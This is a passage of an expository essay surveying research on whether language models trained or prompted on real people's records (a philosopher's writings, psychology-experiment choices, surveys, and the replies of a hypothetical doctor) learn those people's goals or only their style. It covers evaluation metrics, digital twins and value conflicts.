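A rationalization may still reveal something that her choices don't. Suppose she sincerely says that comfort comes first but keeps prescribing a cheap drug that makes people ill. She may be wrong about what she wants, or she may want comfort and be failing to provide it. Her prescriptions alone can't show which is true, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. The company could show her the pattern and ask about it. If she changes her prescriptions, she probably meant what she said about comfort, and if she defends them, her reasons are likely to be more informative than her usual explanation.

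## Models built from the records of real people

Real people's records are messier than the synthetic examples in most experiments on character and values. Researchers have built models from these records in three ways. Some fine-tune a separate model on each person's records, as the company is doing with the doctor's replies. Others fine-tune one model on the records of thousands of people, and others leave the model unchanged and put a person's records in its prompt.

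Only a model fine-tuned on one person's records directly tests whether such training teaches that person's goals. The other two kinds still show how well anyone can predict a person's choices from their records.

### Fine-tuned on one person

In March 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked both Dennett and the model ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and animal suffering. They collected four answers to each question from the model, without picking the best ones (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023).

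Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They chose correctly 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing and the 80 percent or more that the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well, at 48 percent. People recruited online, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, did little better than chance.

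The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Some participants had noticed that Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used surnames. The experts did worst on whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they can't act on them. Only five experts chose his answer, while eleven chose a model-generated answer that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires.

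The answer that sounded most like Dennett contradicted what he had just written. Dennett's own answer seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later said he should have added that chess computers are agents of a very limited kind. The experts were judging what Dennett would typically say, and a model can match that without giving his actual view.

Other answers clearly misrepresented Dennett's views. In one, the model said it was very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer, and the experts rated that answer 1.2 out of 5 on average for resemblance to Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the model copied his style but didn't reliably represent his views. It may even have overdone the style, since its answers contained about 38 different five-word phrases from his works per thousand words, compared with about 24 in his own answers.

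GPT-3 is far behind current models, so we can learn little from its mistakes about what fine-tuning a newer model on a philosopher's writing would achieve. But even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that the model shared Dennett's goals, because he never had to choose between two things he wanted when answering the questions. Similarly, even if the doctor's colleagues couldn't tell her letters from the model's, the model could still be aiming at low cost while she aimed at comfort.

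More recent models of single authors are much better at style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared professional writers' and AI systems' imitations of 50 well-known authors. According to The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors writing styles using just two books*, 159 people judged the passages without knowing who or what had written them, and they preferred those from fine-tuned models to those from the professionals. A model trained on everything Tony Tulathimutte had published used his ribald vocabulary, and one trained on Junot Díaz used his kind of slang with a dry humor that expert readers liked. The judges rated style and quality, so a model could score very well without having learned what either author cares about.

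Fine-tuning on one person has also become cheap enough for everyday products. *Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* presents Panza, an assistant that learns to write emails in its user's style. Developers often save money by training an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original model unchanged. For each large table of parameters *W*, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + s\,B\,A$$

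*B* is a tall, narrow table of numbers, *A* is a short, wide one, and *s* is a fixed number. If *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, *B* is 4,000 by 8, and *A* is 8 by 4,000, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) compares adapters trained separately on different users to see how much of their effect on the model is the same. If the doctor's adapter and a colleague's make the same change, that change reflects something the two doctors have in common and can't explain how her priorities differ from his.

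One person may also leave too few records. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) describes models of retail customers in which a customer gets a personal adapter only if they have at least 300 training examples. Otherwise, the customer shares an adapter with similar shoppers. The doctor's several thousand replies are well above that threshold, but none of them may involve a conflict between cost and comfort.

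*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) scores models on more than style. Evaluators check whether a model's solution to a research problem follows the reasoning of the author it simulates and avoids methods that author has always rejected, such as brute-force data fitting. This is closer to a test of values, but a model could pass by learning to avoid certain methods out of habit. Adding problems where the author's usual objection to a method doesn't apply would help distinguish values from habit.

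### Fine-tuned on many people

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by training a single adapter for Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each session as text and calculated the loss only on the person's choices, so this is behavioral cloning of a whole population.

The researchers then tested Centaur on people it had not trained on, and on experiments that differed more and more from the training data. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

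| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure, with three options to explore instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject, logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama when the task's story used carpets instead of spaceships, so it had learned more than which words go together in the training experiments. It seems to have learned some general facts about how people explore and learn from rewards.

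Centaur has the same parameters for everyone. Its only information about a new person is the choices that person has already made in the session, which are included in its prompt. In the spaceship game, some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, while others plan using what they know about where each ship tends to go. When Centaur played the game itself, its runs included both strategies and mixtures of them, as human runs do. A model can reproduce this mix without identifying which strategy any particular person uses.

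In games like this one, the instructions also tell everyone to look for treasure, so Centaur's success is much stronger evidence about how people pursue a goal they are given than about which goal they would choose themselves.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later assembled a larger collection, with 208,021 participants, for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Centaur still predicted people better on experiments it had not trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers also prompted other models with facts about each participant, including age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individuals (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations), even in experiments on child development, where age should matter.

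They also found that models trained to be assistants usually predicted people slightly worse than the pretrained models they came from, and that the gap was larger in newer models. The company might therefore do better to start from a pretrained model, which has less of a default persona to overcome.

### Given a person's records in the prompt

Researchers call a model of one real person a digital twin. Most digital twins are ordinary models given a long prompt with the person's records and an instruction to answer as that person would. A good result from such a twin is evidence that the model can represent the person's opinions or goals while imitating the person. It can't show that training gave the model those goals, because the model wasn't fine-tuned on the person's records.

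In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, so the researchers could compare how closely each person's AI twin matched their answers with how closely the person matched their own earlier answers.

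A twin's normalized accuracy is its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1 means the twin matches the person as well as the person matches themselves. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes scores from an earlier version of the study. The interview twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, which asks about attitudes and background, but only 0.66 on the games.

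The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, shows a similar contrast. Twins based on interviews gave the person's actual survey answer 69.4 percent of the time, and adding other survey answers to the prompt raised this to 72.8 percent. Twins given only demographic facts matched 60.4 percent of answers, and the participants themselves matched 79.5 percent. In the games, twins with both interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so two hours of conversation and a long survey did not make the twins more accurate than that baseline.

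Some of the success on surveys came from looking up answers in the interviews. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The person's wording mattered very little. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

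The games come closer to testing priorities, because players must weigh their own earnings against fairness or trust. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake.

They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. With a new person's interview and survey answers in its prompt, it reached 75.2 percent on the General Social Survey. In the games, it gave the same answers for nearly everyone, so its low error of 0.24 does not show a real improvement.

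### How a twin can be accurate and miss the person

When answers are on a scale, researchers often measure accuracy by how close the twin's answer *t* is to the human's answer *h*:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|h-t|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

Suppose four people rate, from 1 to 7, how much they would mind a drug's side effects, and they answer 3, 4, 4 and 5. The next table compares three invented models.

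| Model's answers for the four people | Average accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.92 | None, since the answers don't vary |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.83 | −1 |

The model that gives everyone a 4 has the highest accuracy, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. The model that answers 5, 6, 6 and 7 ranks people correctly by how much they mind side effects, but it scores lowest because it overstates how much everyone minds. A model that ranks people in reverse order still scores 0.83, because most people are close to the middle.

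Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large test of prompted twins. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset by Olivier Toubia and colleagues with 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each about personality, thinking skills, money and other topics. The original participants took part in 19 new studies, and GPT-4.1 answered the same questions in the role of each person, with that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

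| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was not far above the 0.629 that random answers reached, and the model did nearly as well without any information about the person. The correlation, a more informative measure, shows that the 500 answers helped the model only slightly in judging who would score higher than whom. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to the real person's (a distance of 0.175 compared with 0.252).

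A twin's performance depends heavily on what it has to predict. Kinzinger and Hartmann built prompted twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 survey questions left out of the prompts. Across 60 combinations of model and prompt, the highest accuracy was 78.8 percent and the highest correlation was 0.590. The test questions came from the same survey as the records, so many were probably related to facts in the prompt. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article, which is closer to asking the doctor's model about a new drug.

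Getting the average right is even weaker evidence about individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people would not change the average or the spread. In their tests, prompted twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

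This problem is worst for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 and three open models with people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The answers based on posts were not consistently better than general expectations about people or the models' answers without posts. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of a trait's range and often wrong about those at the extremes. Adding more posts didn't reliably help. These are older models, and newer ones may be better at interpreting posts, but a low average error could hide the same failure in any of them. If the doctor's priorities are unusual for a doctor, a test that rewards typical answers is the wrong way to evaluate her model.

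### Which records help

Which records a model uses may matter more than how many it has. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) turned the survey answers of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 into three-part profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions, and their preferences and priorities. Two small prompted models predicted held-out answers about 1.2 percentage points better from these profiles than from the full survey.

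Most of the gain came from the part on preferences and priorities. Adding it to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 points with one model and 1.22 with the other, while adding the part on decision-making had no clear overall effect. The improvement was mostly on questions about whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The researchers didn't compare the addition with other text of equal length, so some of the gain may have come simply from having more relevant information.

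In a related study of purchases, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had a language model search for the features that mattered, using 20 people and 20 products. It selected how much a person restrains their spending and how much they like distinctive brands. The researchers then tested these two features on 30 other people and 20 other products. Given answers to only seven relevant survey questions and a rule for using them, a prompted model predicted purchases correctly 62.3 percent of the time, up from 57.3 percent with the full survey. Against the answers the same people gave in a later survey, its accuracy rose from 55.8 to 62.6 percent.

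These scores are modest for yes-or-no questions, but the method has an advantage for studying goals because anyone can read the rule and see what it implies for a new case. A rule about spending restraint implies that a thrifty shopper who refuses a juice at $9 may buy it at $3. The experiment didn't test this because it showed each product at only one price. Changing the price would show whether the model had learned something about thrift or only which products thrifty people tend to refuse.

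### When goals conflict

Most of these tests measure style, opinions or ordinary choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) looks at priorities instead, using decisions that involve trade-offs. People and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as how much each drinks. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker much less often than people did. After fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions, the models chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. They also began to express indecision in many cases, which none of them had done before.

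This model was fine-tuned on many people's choices, so its results show that such training can change how a model weighs one consideration against another, but not that it can learn one person's weights. The test decisions came from the same population and kind of problem as the training data, so a model that had learned only to prefer the lighter drinker would do well without having learned why drinking matters. If drinking matters because it could damage the new kidney, past drinking should count for less when a patient has stopped for good.

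Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, work with real people's priorities more directly. They took 152 people's scores on a questionnaire about 19 values, such as security and achievement, and wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict. For each request, the system picks the two values with the highest scores on

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

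Here *u*ᵥ is how much the person cares about value *v* compared with their own average, and *r*ᵥ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how relevant the value is to the request. Suppose a request involves security (relevance 1) and achievement (relevance 0.5), and the person's scores for them are 0.6 and 0.8. Security gets 0.6 and achievement gets 0.4, so security comes first even though the person cares more about achievement in general.

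Prompting with only the selected values produced advice that fit people's profiles better than prompting with the whole profile. Adding adapters improved the fit further, but the researchers trained one adapter for each value, not for each person. They also say they weren't trying to predict what people would choose. Their evaluation compares the values expressed in the advice with a questionnaire, so a high score means the advice sounds like something a person with those values would appreciate. It doesn't show whether that person would actually give up a promotion for a safer job.

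Questionnaires are a risky way to check the model as well. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted models with personas, then measured the models' self-descriptions and their behavior in separate conversations. The personas made the self-descriptions more stable in most cases and often more distinct, but they did not generally make the models' behavior match.

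### A person who gives two answers

People don't always agree with themselves, so no model can match them perfectly. In the purchase study, people gave the same answer in both surveys 85 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues treat this as a reference ceiling for a model, which is sensible but slightly too strict. Suppose someone would buy a certain juice with probability *p* each time we ask, where *p* is more than one half. The chance of getting the same answer twice is

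$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.85 when *p* is about 0.92. A model that always predicts the more likely answer would then be right about 92 percent of the time, more often than the person's two answers agree. If *p* differs between products, the best possible score is between 85 and 92 percent. The calculation assumes that the person's tendency stays the same and that one answer doesn't affect the next.

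Over longer periods, the tendency may change. Dennett's model learned from books and articles written over decades, so when experts preferred its answer about robots to his, they were partly comparing him with his younger self. The doctor's replies might also span ten years. Perhaps she prioritized low cost while she worked in a poor neighborhood and comfort after she moved. If the training data leave out the dates and the move, the model may learn a compromise that she never held.

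Testing on a random sample of her replies might not reveal the problem, because a model that compromises between the two periods could score fairly well on both. The company would learn more by training on the older replies and testing on the newest. But if the model did badly, the company would still have to ask her whether her priorities had changed or only her patients.
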